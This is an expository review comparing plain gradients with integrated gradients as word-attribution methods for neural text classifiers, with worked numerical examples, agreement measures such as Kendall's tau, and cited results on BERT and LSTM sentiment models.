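# Agreement between plain gradients and integrated gradients in text classifiers

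## Plain gradients, integrated gradients and measures of agreement

A text classifier is a program that assigns a passage one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell why a classifier made a particular decision just by reading them. Attribution methods are meant to explain a single prediction by scoring how much each word of the input mattered to it. Two of the most common methods use derivatives. The plain gradient, also called the vanilla gradient or saliency, is the derivative of the classifier's output at the actual text. Integrated gradients (IG) averages derivatives over a series of inputs from an empty text to the actual one.

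Plain gradients and integrated gradients can rank the words of the same text quite differently. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film-review sentence in which "eastwood" ranks first by the plain gradient, near the middle by integrated gradients, and last by gradient × input, a third method that is easily confused with the plain gradient. A developer who suspects the classifier of reacting to the names of film people could hardly tell from these rankings whether it does.

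### From text to class score

A classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it looks up an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training (768 in the standard version of BERT). The network uses the embeddings to compute a logit for each class, which can be any number. A final function then turns the logits into probabilities between 0 and 1. The class score that the attribution method differentiates can be either the logit or the probability.

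In a two-class model with a single logit, taking the gradient of the probability p instead of the logit cannot change the plain gradient's ranking of the tokens. By the chain rule, the derivative of p is the derivative of the logit times p(1 − p), and that factor is the same for every token. The ranking can change for IG, because IG adds up derivatives at many points and the factor differs from point to point. Bastings and colleagues found that switching between logits and probabilities altered their results for IG but made little difference to the other gradient methods.

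Most of the measurements come from three kinds of network. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes tokens in order and keeps a running memory, with learned gates that control what enters and leaves it. BERT, which Google released in 2018, processes all tokens together through a stack of layers, in which each token's representation depends on all the others. It learns general patterns of language by filling in masked words before it is trained for a particular task. DistilBERT is a smaller version with half as many layers, trained to reproduce BERT's outputs. These models are small and old by the standards of 2026, but researchers still use them to study attribution. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), for instance, tests gradient × input and IG on BERT and DistilBERT.

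### The plain gradient and its reductions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, took the plain gradient over from research on images. The class score S is a complicated function of the embeddings, but close to any given text a linear function approximates it:

S(e) ≈ w · e + b, with w = ∂S/∂e

Here e is the embedding and w is the vector of derivatives. If an entry of w is large, a small change in the corresponding coordinate of e changes the class score a lot, so the plain gradient measures sensitivity. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in a later review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, that gradients reflect the response of the prediction to "infinitesimal changes in inputs".

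All three recurrent networks that Li and colleagues trained had high gradients at "hate" and lower ones elsewhere in the sentence "I hate the movie". On the longer sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network correctly predicted very negative sentiment, but its large gradients were all on the second clause. The network confidently labelled that clause positive when given it alone, so it must have relied on the first clause, where the gradients were small, to classify the full sentence. Li and colleagues saw this as a limitation of first derivatives, which may be too rough an approximation where the network is highly nonlinear.

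An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, so each token has hundreds of derivatives, and researchers must choose a rule, called a reduction, to combine them into one score. The L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) uses the L2 norm and a dot product equivalent to gradient × input. The two norms can rank tokens differently. For example, a token with derivatives (0.4, 0) has a larger L2 norm but a smaller L1 norm than one with derivatives (0.25, 0.25).

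The mean is easier to misread, because papers use the word for two different scores. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022), a study of inference data, averages the absolute values of the plain gradient, which ranks tokens exactly as the L1 norm does. Bastings and colleagues average the raw derivatives, with their signs. Under that rule, a token with derivatives (0.3, −0.3) scores zero, below a token with (0.1, 0.1), although the network is three times as sensitive to each coordinate of the first token.

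Keeping the signs also doesn't show whether a word counted for or against the class. A positive derivative in one dimension means only that a higher value there would raise the class score, and the word's current value might be high or low. Absolute values avoid the cancellation, but as *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) points out, they express only sensitivity, not which way a word pushed the decision.

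### Gradient × input

To get a score with a usable sign, one can multiply each derivative by the corresponding coordinate of the embedding and add up the products. This dot product is gradient × input. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, arrived at it by asking for the derivative with respect to the word itself. They represent a word as a "one-hot" vector, a long column of zeros with a single 1 at the word's place in the dictionary. Multiplying the matrix of all embeddings by this column picks out the word's own embedding. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the 1 is then the dot product of the word's embedding and the gradient that arrives there. (Denil and colleagues went on to use its absolute value, so even this method does not always appear in signed form.)

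The multiplication changes what the score means. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish local methods, which describe the effect of a tiny change around the input, from global ones, which describe the effect of a feature compared with a baseline. They illustrate this with a linear model of the capital that two investments will yield in ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The local attributions are the derivatives, 1.05 and 10, which rank the second investment far higher. If an investor has put 1,000 into the first and 50 into the second, the products are 1,050 and 500, so the first accounts for most of the capital. Both rankings are correct, because the derivatives show where the next unit of money would add most, while the products show where the present total comes from.

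The plain gradient is local in this sense, while gradient × input and IG are global. Papers use the word "gradient" loosely. For example, the paper that introduced IG uses pictures to argue that IG is better than "gradients". Those pictures show the product of the gradient and the image, so they are evidence about gradient × input, not the plain gradient. Ancona and colleagues dropped the absolute-value gradient from their comparison because it hides negative evidence. Such choices are one reason why few numerical results directly compare the plain gradient with IG.

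### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced IG to address saturation, where a feature has already had its full effect and changing it slightly does not change the output. For example, suppose a function of one variable rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 its value is 1, entirely because of x, but its derivative is zero, so both the plain gradient and gradient × input give x no importance.

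Their remedy is to collect derivatives on the way. The user picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, and IG follows the straight line from x′ to the real input x. For each coordinate i the score is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the class score and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average derivative along the line. In the one-variable example with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, the average is 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the function. In practice a program replaces the integral by a sum over evenly spaced points; Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps usually enough. With a single step and a zero baseline, the sum reduces to gradient × input.

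Saturation does not always change how the plain gradient ranks words, though it is often given as the reason the two methods disagree. When a two-class model's predicted probability p is near 1, the factor p(1 − p) shrinks all the derivatives of the probability in the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. Saturation inside the network distorts the ranking when it flattens the response to some tokens more than to others.

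For text, x is the whole sequence of embeddings, and a token's score is the sum over the dimensions of its embedding, as Liu and Avci (2019) explain in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*. IG therefore needs no separate choice of norm, but it does need a baseline, and text has no obvious one. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend embeddings of all zeros. No real word has such an embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents a complete lack of importance. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes baselines that replace every word with a mask or padding token but keep the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text. These special tokens get an IG score of exactly zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for them. The plain gradient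 may well give them high scores, so including or excluding them can change the result of a comparison.

Unlike the plain gradient, IG also satisfies completeness, which means that its scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), the change in the class score between baseline and text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the following proof. Let g(α) be the class score at a fraction α of the way along the line. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum, over all coordinates, of the derivative at that point times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), on the left and the sum of the IG scores on the right. Each IG score is therefore a share of the change in the class score, and it can be negative when a word pulled the class score down.

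Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f = x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the plain gradient is 1 for each variable. With a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives each variable 1/2; with a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first variable 0 and the second 1. Both results are correct for their baselines. The theory also singles out IG less firmly than its inventors believed. They presented the straight line as the only path that treats interchangeable variables alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later authors found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer four new sets of conditions, each of which only IG meets within a chosen class of methods. Failing these conditions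 does not make the plain gradient a bad measure of sensitivity.

### The tasks and their data

The experiments cover four tasks. In sentiment classification, the model classifies a text as favourable or unfavourable. For example, it should label "A truly, stunningly idiotic film", from a review that Denil and colleagues reprint, as negative. The usual datasets are SST-2, the two-class form of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and IMDb. The Treebank has 11,855 sentences from film reviews, and the SST-2 texts average about 20 tokens. IMDb has 50,000 labelled reviews, split evenly between training and testing, and they are about ten times as long as the SST-2 texts.

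Topic classification sorts texts by subject. AG News is a collection of short news items in four categories (world, sports, business, and science and technology). "Oil prices jump after refinery fire" would belong under business. 20 Newsgroups consists of posts to twenty online discussion groups, and the model predicts which group each post came from.

The other two are pair tasks, which take two texts as input. In natural language inference, the model predicts whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" contradicts "The man is asleep". SNLI's first sentences come from photo captions, and MNLI's come from a wider range of written and spoken English. In paraphrase detection, the model predicts whether two texts mean the same thing, as "How do I learn to cook?" and "What is the best way to learn cooking?"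 do. Quora Question Pairs contains pairs of questions from the question-and-answer site Quora. Pair tasks are awkward for any method that scores each token on its own, because separate scores cannot express a relation between words, like the contradiction between "playing" and "asleep".

### Measures of agreement

Kendall's tau compares two rankings. It is the number of token pairs that both methods put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 (exact reversal) to 1 (identical order). If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means that the methods put three-quarters of the pairs in the same order.

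Pearson's r uses the scores themselves. It is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it reaches 1 when one set is a rising linear function of the other. The most extreme scores dominate it. Suppose one method gives four tokens the scores 10, 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 10, 3, 2 and 1. Pearson's r is 0.92, because both methods score the first token far above the rest. Tau is 0, because they order the other three in reverse. *DifFRACT* (2026), on image-generating models, reports a similar gap in one part of its data, with a median Pearson correlation of 0.76 and a median rank correlation (Spearman's, a relative of tau) of 0.56. It attributes the gap to a few strong effects that agree well among many weaker ones that do not.

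Top-k overlap is the share of one method's k highest-ranked tokens that are also among the other method's k highest. It suits a reader who looks only at the highlighted words, but its value depends on the length of the text. Two random rankings of n tokens share k/n of their top k on average, so an overlap of 0.5 for the top ten tokens is chance level in a 20-token sentence but ten times chance level in a 200-token review. Bastings and colleagues use a similar measure, "precision at k", to compare one method's top tokens with clue words that the experimenters planted, rather than with another method's top tokens.

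Researchers normally compute such a measure for each text and then average the results, as *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) does in the related field of tracing predictions to training examples. Whether a high value is good depends on the comparison. For example, *Contrast-CAT* (2025) calculates tau between one method's rankings for two different classes, where a low value is better.

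An agreement figure is direct if it comes from comparing the plain gradient with IG on the same predictions, and indirect if it comes from comparing one of them with something else, such as the model's attention weights. Indirect figures only loosely constrain the direct one. For example, if the plain gradient and IG each have a Pearson correlation of 0.5 with a third set of scores on some text, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

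There is one more trap, and it comes from the signs. Take the phrase "charming overlong film", which a classifier labels positive, and suppose that the methods give these scores:

| Token | Plain gradient (norm) | IG, signed | IG, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| overlong | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| film | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both methods give "charming" and "overlong" scores that are large in absolute value and "film" a small one. But "overlong" lowered the prediction, so its signed IG score is the lowest of the three, while its gradient norm, which cannot be negative, is the second highest. The methods order two of the three token pairs the same way and one the opposite way, so tau is 1/3. Pearson's r is about 0.19, and the methods share one of their top two tokens. With absolute IG scores, tau is 1, r is 0.999 and the top two tokens are the same.

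Comparing unsigned with signed scores can create disagreement even when the classifier and the phrase stay the same, because a text can contain evidence both for and against a class, as mixed reviews do. Taking absolute values of both sets of scores removes this artefact, but it also removes the information about whether a word counted for or against the class. Practice varies. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) lists the plain gradient only as an absolute measure, but considers both signed and absolute versions of gradient × input and IG. A published correlation is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

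### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two things that people may want from an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, which for an attribution means what the model used. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and researchers commonly measure it by comparing attribution scores with words that readers have highlighted.

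Plausibility and faithfulness diverge whenever a model reaches its decision in a way that people would not. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT models trained on IMDb largely ignore the text of a review if it contains an explicit rating such as "3 out of 10". A faithful attribution for such a review would put the weight on the rating. A reader asked to mark the important words might well choose "dull" and "lifeless", so an attribution that highlighted those words would look better but be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who consults a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case in that setting. They conclude that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness, since people who already understood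 the model would not need the explanation.

They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, for a given model, task and kind of input, rather than as yes or no. Any attribution is an approximation and loses information, so someone who looks hard enough can always find an input on which it fails. Agreement is a third property. The plain gradient and IG could agree because both reflect what the model used, or because both miss it in the same way. They could also disagree while each correctly measures its own quantity, as with the two investments.

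## Sentiment: why simple models give agreement and others may not

Gradient × input and IG provably agree on a simple classifier and agree less as the classifier gets more complicated. The plain gradient mostly does not follow this pattern, because it cannot rank the words even on the simplest sentiment classifier. Some cases small enough to work out by hand show why, and also help interpret the few measurements on real sentiment models. All of them use a baseline of zeros for IG.

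### Linear classifiers

Take a classifier that averages the embeddings of a text's n tokens and computes its logit from the average:

S = w · (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n + b

Here w is a vector of learned weights and b is a constant. The derivative of S with respect to any one embedding is w/n. This vector doesn't depend on the word, so every token has the same plain gradient, and no reduction can separate "superb" from "the". For IG, the derivative is w/n all along the path, so its average is w/n, and token i gets the score eᵢ · w/n, which is also its gradient × input.

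Suppose the embeddings have two dimensions, w is (4, −2), b is 0, and the text is "superb acting dull plot". With four tokens, w/n is (1, −0.5), and the scores are:

| Token | Embedding | Plain gradient (L2 norm) | Gradient × input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | (0.9, −0.4) | 1.12 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| acting | (0.2, 0.2) | 1.12 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| dull | (−0.6, 0.4) | 1.12 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| plot | (0.1, 0.2) | 1.12 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

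The IG scores add up to the logit, 0.4. They also give the exact effect of removing each word. For example, replacing the embedding of "dull" with zeros raises the logit by 0.8, regardless of which other words have already been removed.

The measures of agreement are not informative on this example because the plain gradient gives every token the same score. Pearson's r is undefined, since it divides by the standard deviation of those scores, which is zero. Tau is 0 because the plain gradient ranks no token above another, and top-k overlap depends on how the software breaks ties. A researcher who saw a tau of 0 might conclude that the model was too complicated for a local method, when it is about as simple as a text classifier can be.

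The picture changes if the classifier takes word counts as its input, as many older sentiment classifiers do:

S = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + b

where xⱼ is the number of times word j occurs and aⱼ is its weight. The derivative with respect to xⱼ is aⱼ, and the IG score is aⱼxⱼ. For a word that occurs once these are the same number, so the plain gradient and IG agree perfectly on a text without repetitions, as long as both keep their signs. Repetition can break the agreement. If "good" has a weight of 0.5 and occurs three times, while "superb" has a weight of 1.2 and occurs once, the plain gradient puts "superb" first (1.2 against 0.5) and IG puts "good" first (1.5 against 1.2). Words that do not occur at all also have non-zero derivatives, although their IG scores are zero, so the comparison only makes sense for words in the text.

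For texts of a fixed length n, the count model produces exactly the same logits as the embedding model if each weight aⱼ equals w · eⱼ/n. The plain gradient of the count model is then the gradient × input of the embedding model, which is how Denil and colleagues arrived at gradient × input. So whether the plain gradient agrees with IG on a linear classifier depends on what counts as the input. Researchers who work with neural networks nearly always differentiate with respect to the embeddings, where the plain gradient is uninformative in the linear case.

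### A sigmoid on top

Using a sigmoid to turn the logit into a probability p does not change the plain gradient's ranking of tokens, because it multiplies every token's derivative by the same factor, p(1 − p). If the logit is linear, the integrated gradients ranking does not change either.

Suppose a count model has a bias of 0 and the text contains two words, once each, with weights 4 and 2. The logit is 6, p is 0.9975, and p(1 − p) is about 0.0025. The derivatives of the probability are 0.0099 and 0.0049. Along the IG path, the factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at the baseline to 0.0025 at the text, but at each point it is the same for both words, so the IG scores are also in the ratio 4 to 2. They are 0.332 and 0.166, which add up to the rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.9975. The IG scores are about 34 times as large as the derivatives, but both methods rank the words in the same order.

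### Saturation inside the model, and products

Things go differently if saturation affects one word and not another. To keep the arithmetic short, give each word an embedding with a single dimension, so that the plain gradient needs no reduction. Let the class score be

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, 1) + 0.2·x₂

and let the text be (2, 1). One can think of the first word as "masterpiece", which settles the matter once it is strong enough, and of the second as "pleasant", which always adds a little. The first term is the same saturating function as before, with a derivative of 0 and an IG score of 1 at x₁ = 2. The second word's slope is 0.2 throughout, so it scores 0.2 by both methods. IG is (1, 0.2), the plain gradient is (0, 0.2), and the order has reversed, with a tau of −1.

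The example adds a second word to a one-variable network that Sundararajan and colleagues use to argue against gradients, so that the plain gradient produces a wrong-looking ranking instead of just a missing score. Both rankings are accurate, because the gradient reflects that making "masterpiece" slightly weaker would not change the score, while IG reflects that deleting it would lower it by a full point. The disagreement is specific to this text. With the same model at (0.8, 1), the plain gradient is (1, 0.2) and IG is (0.8, 0.2), so the two methods agree on the order.

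The two methods can also disagree without saturation. For f = x₁·x₂ at (1, 3), the derivative with respect to each variable is the value of the other, so the plain gradient is (3, 1). Along the IG path, the derivative with respect to x₁ rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, which IG multiplies by x₁ = 1. The derivative with respect to x₂ rises from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, which IG multiplies by x₂ = 3. The plain gradient therefore gives x₁, the smaller factor, three times the score of x₂, while IG gives both a score of 1.5.

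Language models contain many such products. The gates of an LSTM multiply its memory by numbers that depend on the words, and BERT multiplies each token's representation by attention weights that depend on the other tokens. So even if a sentiment model never saturated, its plain gradient and IG would probably not rank words identically.

### Networks without bias terms

IG needs no integration on linear networks or on many nonlinear ones. Networks often compute weighted sums of their inputs, add a constant called a bias to each sum, and pass the result through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) proved in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that without the biases, IG with a zero baseline is exactly gradient × input.

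Without biases, multiplying the whole input by some α between 0 and 1 multiplies every weighted sum by α. No sum changes sign, so no ReLU switches on or off between the baseline and the text. The derivative is therefore constant along the path, and its average equals its value at the text.

Two functions show how a bias can make the gradient and IG differ. The function min(x₁, x₂) equals x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so it is a small ReLU network without biases. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the quantity inside the ReLU is never positive, so the unit stays off and the gradient is constant. The function min(x₁, 1) equals x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − 1), where the −1 is a bias. On the path from 0 to 2, this unit switches on halfway, so the gradient at 2 differs from the average gradient along the path, which IG uses.

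Hesse and colleagues' proof is more general. Suppose that scaling the input by α scales the output by αᵏ. Differentiating both sides shows that the derivative at the point αx is αᵏ⁻¹ times the derivative at x. The average of αᵏ⁻¹ between 0 and 1 is 1/k, so IG equals gradient × input divided by k. A bias-free ReLU network has k = 1. The product x₁·x₂ has k = 2, and its IG scores are indeed half of its gradient × input. Since k is the same for every token, gradient × input and IG give the same ranking for all such functions. The plain gradient need not, as the last row of this table shows:

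| Function | Input | Plain gradient | Gradient × input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x₁, 1) + 0.2·x₂ | (2, 1) | (0, 0.2) | (0, 0.2) | (1, 0.2) |
| x₁·x₂ | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (3, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| min(x₁, x₂) | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| ReLU(x₁ + 2·x₂) | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |

Sarpong and Commey write that gradient × input satisfies completeness only for linear functions. That condition is too strict, because the scores in the third and fourth rows add up to the outputs, 1 and 5 respectively, although neither function is linear.

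In a network with biases, gradient × input leaves part of the output unexplained, and *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) attributes that part to the biases. The output of a ReLU network equals the sum of gradient × input over all inputs, plus the sum of each bias times the output's derivative with respect to it. For example, min(x₁, 1) can be written as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − 1), which has a bias of −1. At x₁ = 2, gradient × input is 0. The derivative with respect to the bias is −1, so the bias term is 1, which is the entire output. IG has no separate entry for biases and assigns this 1 to the word.

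Hesse and colleagues removed the biases from several networks and found that accuracy fell surprisingly little. BERT would not meet the theory's conditions even without biases, because it uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and its attention weights do not scale with the input. The full-gradient paper treats what such functions add as "implicit" biases and reports that in practical networks these are often much larger than the explicit ones. The theory therefore does not guarantee that gradient × input and IG agree on BERT, and it does not guarantee that the plain gradient agrees with IG on any network.

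### Two networks trained on IMDb

In 2017, Ancona and colleagues tested how far these results carry over to trained sentiment models, using two small networks on IMDb reviews. Both networks used only the 5,000 most frequent words and at most 500 words per review, with a 32-number embedding for each word. The first passed the embeddings through a single hidden layer of 250 ReLU units and then to the output. The second used an LSTM with 64 units instead of the hidden layer. Both were 87.3% accurate.

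On these networks they compared gradient × input, IG and three other methods. Occlusion sets one word at a time to zero and records the change in the output. DeepLIFT approximates IG in a single backward pass by replacing each unit's derivative with the unit's average slope between baseline and input. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the layers in proportion to what each unit contributed. In networks with only ReLU units, it is the same as gradient × input. They left out the plain gradient, so none of their results measures its agreement with IG.

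The sensitivity-n test extends completeness from the whole text to parts of it. A method passes for a given n if, for every set of n words, the words' scores add up to the change in the output from setting them all to zero. This condition is the same as completeness when n is the length of the text, and it is the definition of occlusion when n = 1.

A review with redundant praise shows what the test can detect. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ represent "superb", "brilliant" and "pleasant", each with the value 1, and the class score is min(x₁ + x₂, 1) + 0.2·x₃. Either "superb" or "brilliant" is then enough to bring the first term to its maximum. IG gives the three words 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. Occlusion gives 0, 0 and 0.2, because removing one strong word leaves the other in place. The plain gradient and gradient × input give the same values as occlusion.

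| Words removed | Fall in the class score | Sum of IG scores | Sum of occlusion scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| brilliant | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| pleasant | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| superb, brilliant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| superb, pleasant | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| brilliant, pleasant | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| all three | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Occlusion is right for every single word but wrong for the pair that matters most. IG is right for that pair and for the whole text, but wrong for each strong word on its own. No set of scores could be right everywhere, because "superb" and "brilliant" would each have to score 0 while their scores summed to 1. Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that the methods they tested pass for all n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, in which case the methods all give the same scores.

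Since real models rarely pass exactly, the researchers measured how close each method came. For each review and each n, they drew 100 random sets of n words and computed Pearson's r between the summed scores and the changes in the output. The value of n ranged from 1 to about 80% of the words, and they averaged the results over a thousand samples. These figures are only indirect evidence of agreement between methods, because they compare each method with the model's output.

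On the network with one hidden layer, all the methods gave the same results, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every n. By Ancona and colleagues' theorem, the network must have behaved almost linearly, with each word raising or lowering the output by about the same amount regardless of context, even though 250 ReLU units could have produced interactions. On the LSTM, the methods gave different results. DeepLIFT in particular diverged from IG, which Ancona and colleagues attribute to the LSTM's gates, because DeepLIFT's shortcut fails where the network multiplies two signals. Across their image and text models, occlusion predicted the effect of single features best but got steadily worse as n grew, as in the example above. They recommend IG or DeepLIFT for effects that involve many features at once.

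The two networks had the same accuracy on the same reviews, so a model's accuracy doesn't indicate whether gradient × input and IG will agree on it. All the tested methods were interchangeable on the first network, but this agreement does not extend to the plain gradient. If a network is linear in its embeddings, the derivative at each position is the same vector for every review. The plain gradient would then depend at most on a word's position, not on the word itself, so it would have given a user of the first network almost no information.

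A much later experiment shows that a little nonlinearity can reduce agreement between the methods. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used SST-2 and the 2019 language model GPT-2 Small. They scored the model's internal features instead of tokens. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, split the model's internal state at one layer into 32,768 features, and a small classifier predicted sentiment from them. With a linear classifier, IG and gradient × (input − baseline) are algebraically identical, and their rank correlation was 1.000. With one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units, the correlation fell to 0.80 across 116 features.

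This figure is again only indirect evidence about the plain gradient. The experiment's closest measure to a plain gradient was the L2 norm of the weights from each feature into the hidden layer, which had a correlation of 0.02 with IG. The norm is only a crude stand-in because it does not depend on the input and ignores which units are active. The two methods that agreed at 0.80 both did poorly when Xie and Al-Moubayed increased each feature and measured the change in GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The size of that change had a correlation of 0.28 with IG and 0.20 with gradient × (input − baseline).

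### Measurements on sentiment data

*Evaluating Explanations* (2020) has a direct figure. For sentiment analysis, it gives the share of tokens that two methods have in common among the 10% each ranks highest. The overlaps with IG were:

| Method compared with IG | Overlap of the top 10% |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.10 |
| Gradient × input | 0.16 |
| LIME | 0.16 |
| Plain gradient (norm) | 0.22 |
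| DeepLIFT | 0.23 |
| Attention weights | 0.24 |
| Layer conductance | 0.49 |

LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. Layer conductance applies the path integral from integrated gradients to units inside the network.

An overlap of 0.22 is low. In a review of 200 tokens, each method would highlight 20, and the two lists would share between four and five on average, compared with two for random lists. A user who looked only at the highlighted words would see mostly different words depending on the method.

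Gradient × input overlaps with IG even less than the gradient norm does, which is odd because gradient × input is the one-step version of IG and matches it on linear and bias-free models. The sentiment model must have been far from linear and far from bias-free, or the baseline far from zero. The result is also evidence that the norm's missing sign isn't the only cause of the low overlap, since signed gradient × input should otherwise have come closer to IG than the norm did.

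In its main experiment, *Evaluating Explanations* trained "student" models to imitate a "teacher" model, with the teacher's attributions as extra information during training. Attention weights and IG helped the students most, and the plain gradient and LIME helped least. This is indirect evidence, but it fits the low overlap between the plain gradient and IG, which should have been about equally useful if they had picked much the same words.

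Other work has applied both methods to sentiment models without comparing their rankings. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, used BERT, its relative RoBERTa, and a smaller "distilled" version of each. They reduced both the plain gradient and IG with the L2 norm, which removes the signs from both and so avoids one source of artificial disagreement. They then deleted tokens in order of their scores, highest first, until the model changed its prediction. The table shows the percentage of tokens they had to delete, where a lower number means that the method found the decisive words sooner:

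| Model | SST-2: plain gradient | SST-2: IG | SST-2: random | IMDb: plain gradient | IMDb: IG | IMDb: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 50 | 38 | 61 | 46 | 39 | 58 |
| RoBERTa | 54 | 48 | 67 | 53 | 47 | 58 |
| DistilBERT | 53 | 50 | 66 | 52 | 46 | 63 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 54 | 49 | 69 | 50 | 47 | 66 |

These figures are indirect evidence, but they rule out perfect agreement, because each pair of numbers would be equal if the two methods had ranked the tokens of every text identically. The differences are a poor measure of how much the rankings diverged, since two quite different orders can need the same number of deletions. On a third sentiment dataset, of financial headlines, the plain gradient and IG tied at 68% for BERT, which might mean that they ranked tokens similarly or only that they were similarly successful.

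Zafar and colleagues also trained each model twice, starting from the same pretrained network but with different random values in the layers on top, and compared the top 25% of tokens under the two versions. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in either. For BERT on SST-2, it was 63% for the plain gradient and 53% for IG. For RoBERTa, it was 53% and 37%. Random lists would score about 14%. So IG can highlight quite different tokens in two models that make nearly all the same predictions, which makes an overlap well below 1 between two different methods less worrying than it seems. Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy may be one cause, as several words in a review often praise the film and any of them could be enough to determine the prediction.

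A comparison based on human judgement supports the same conclusion. In *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024), crowd workers judged the top words that seven attribution methods, including the plain gradient and IG, picked from IMDb reviews. The methods picked different words, and IG had the best average result. This suggests that readers can see the difference between the plain gradient and IG, though it doesn't show how large that difference is.

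There seem to be no direct measurements of agreement on SST-2 or IMDb for models newer than BERT and its relatives. The sentiment experiments of 2026 compare IG with gradient × input instead of plain gradients. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* uses DiffID, a score that is higher when adding a ranking's top tokens restores the prediction and deleting them destroys it. On 500 test examples from SST-2, gradient × input scored 0.238 and IG 0.268 with BERT-base. On IMDb the scores were 0.215 and 0.228, but with BERT-large gradient × input scored higher, at 0.195 against 0.162 for IG. Identical rankings would have produced identical scores, so BERT is not close enough to a linear or bias-free network for the two methods to coincide here. These results are indirect evidence even about agreement between IG and gradient × input, because DiffID measures the quality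 of each ranking and not its similarity to another.

Taken together, two other results suggest, but do not establish, that the plain gradient is close to IG on BERT. Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, found that the plain gradient and gradient × input behaved much alike. On SST-5, a five-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the two methods shared four of their top five words: "mess", "disturbing", "slick" and "fine". Deleting words in the order ranked by either method reduced accuracy similarly on four sentiment datasets, including IMDb. Bastings and colleagues found only a minimal difference between gradient × input and zero-baseline IG on BERT, in tests that planted known clues in the text.

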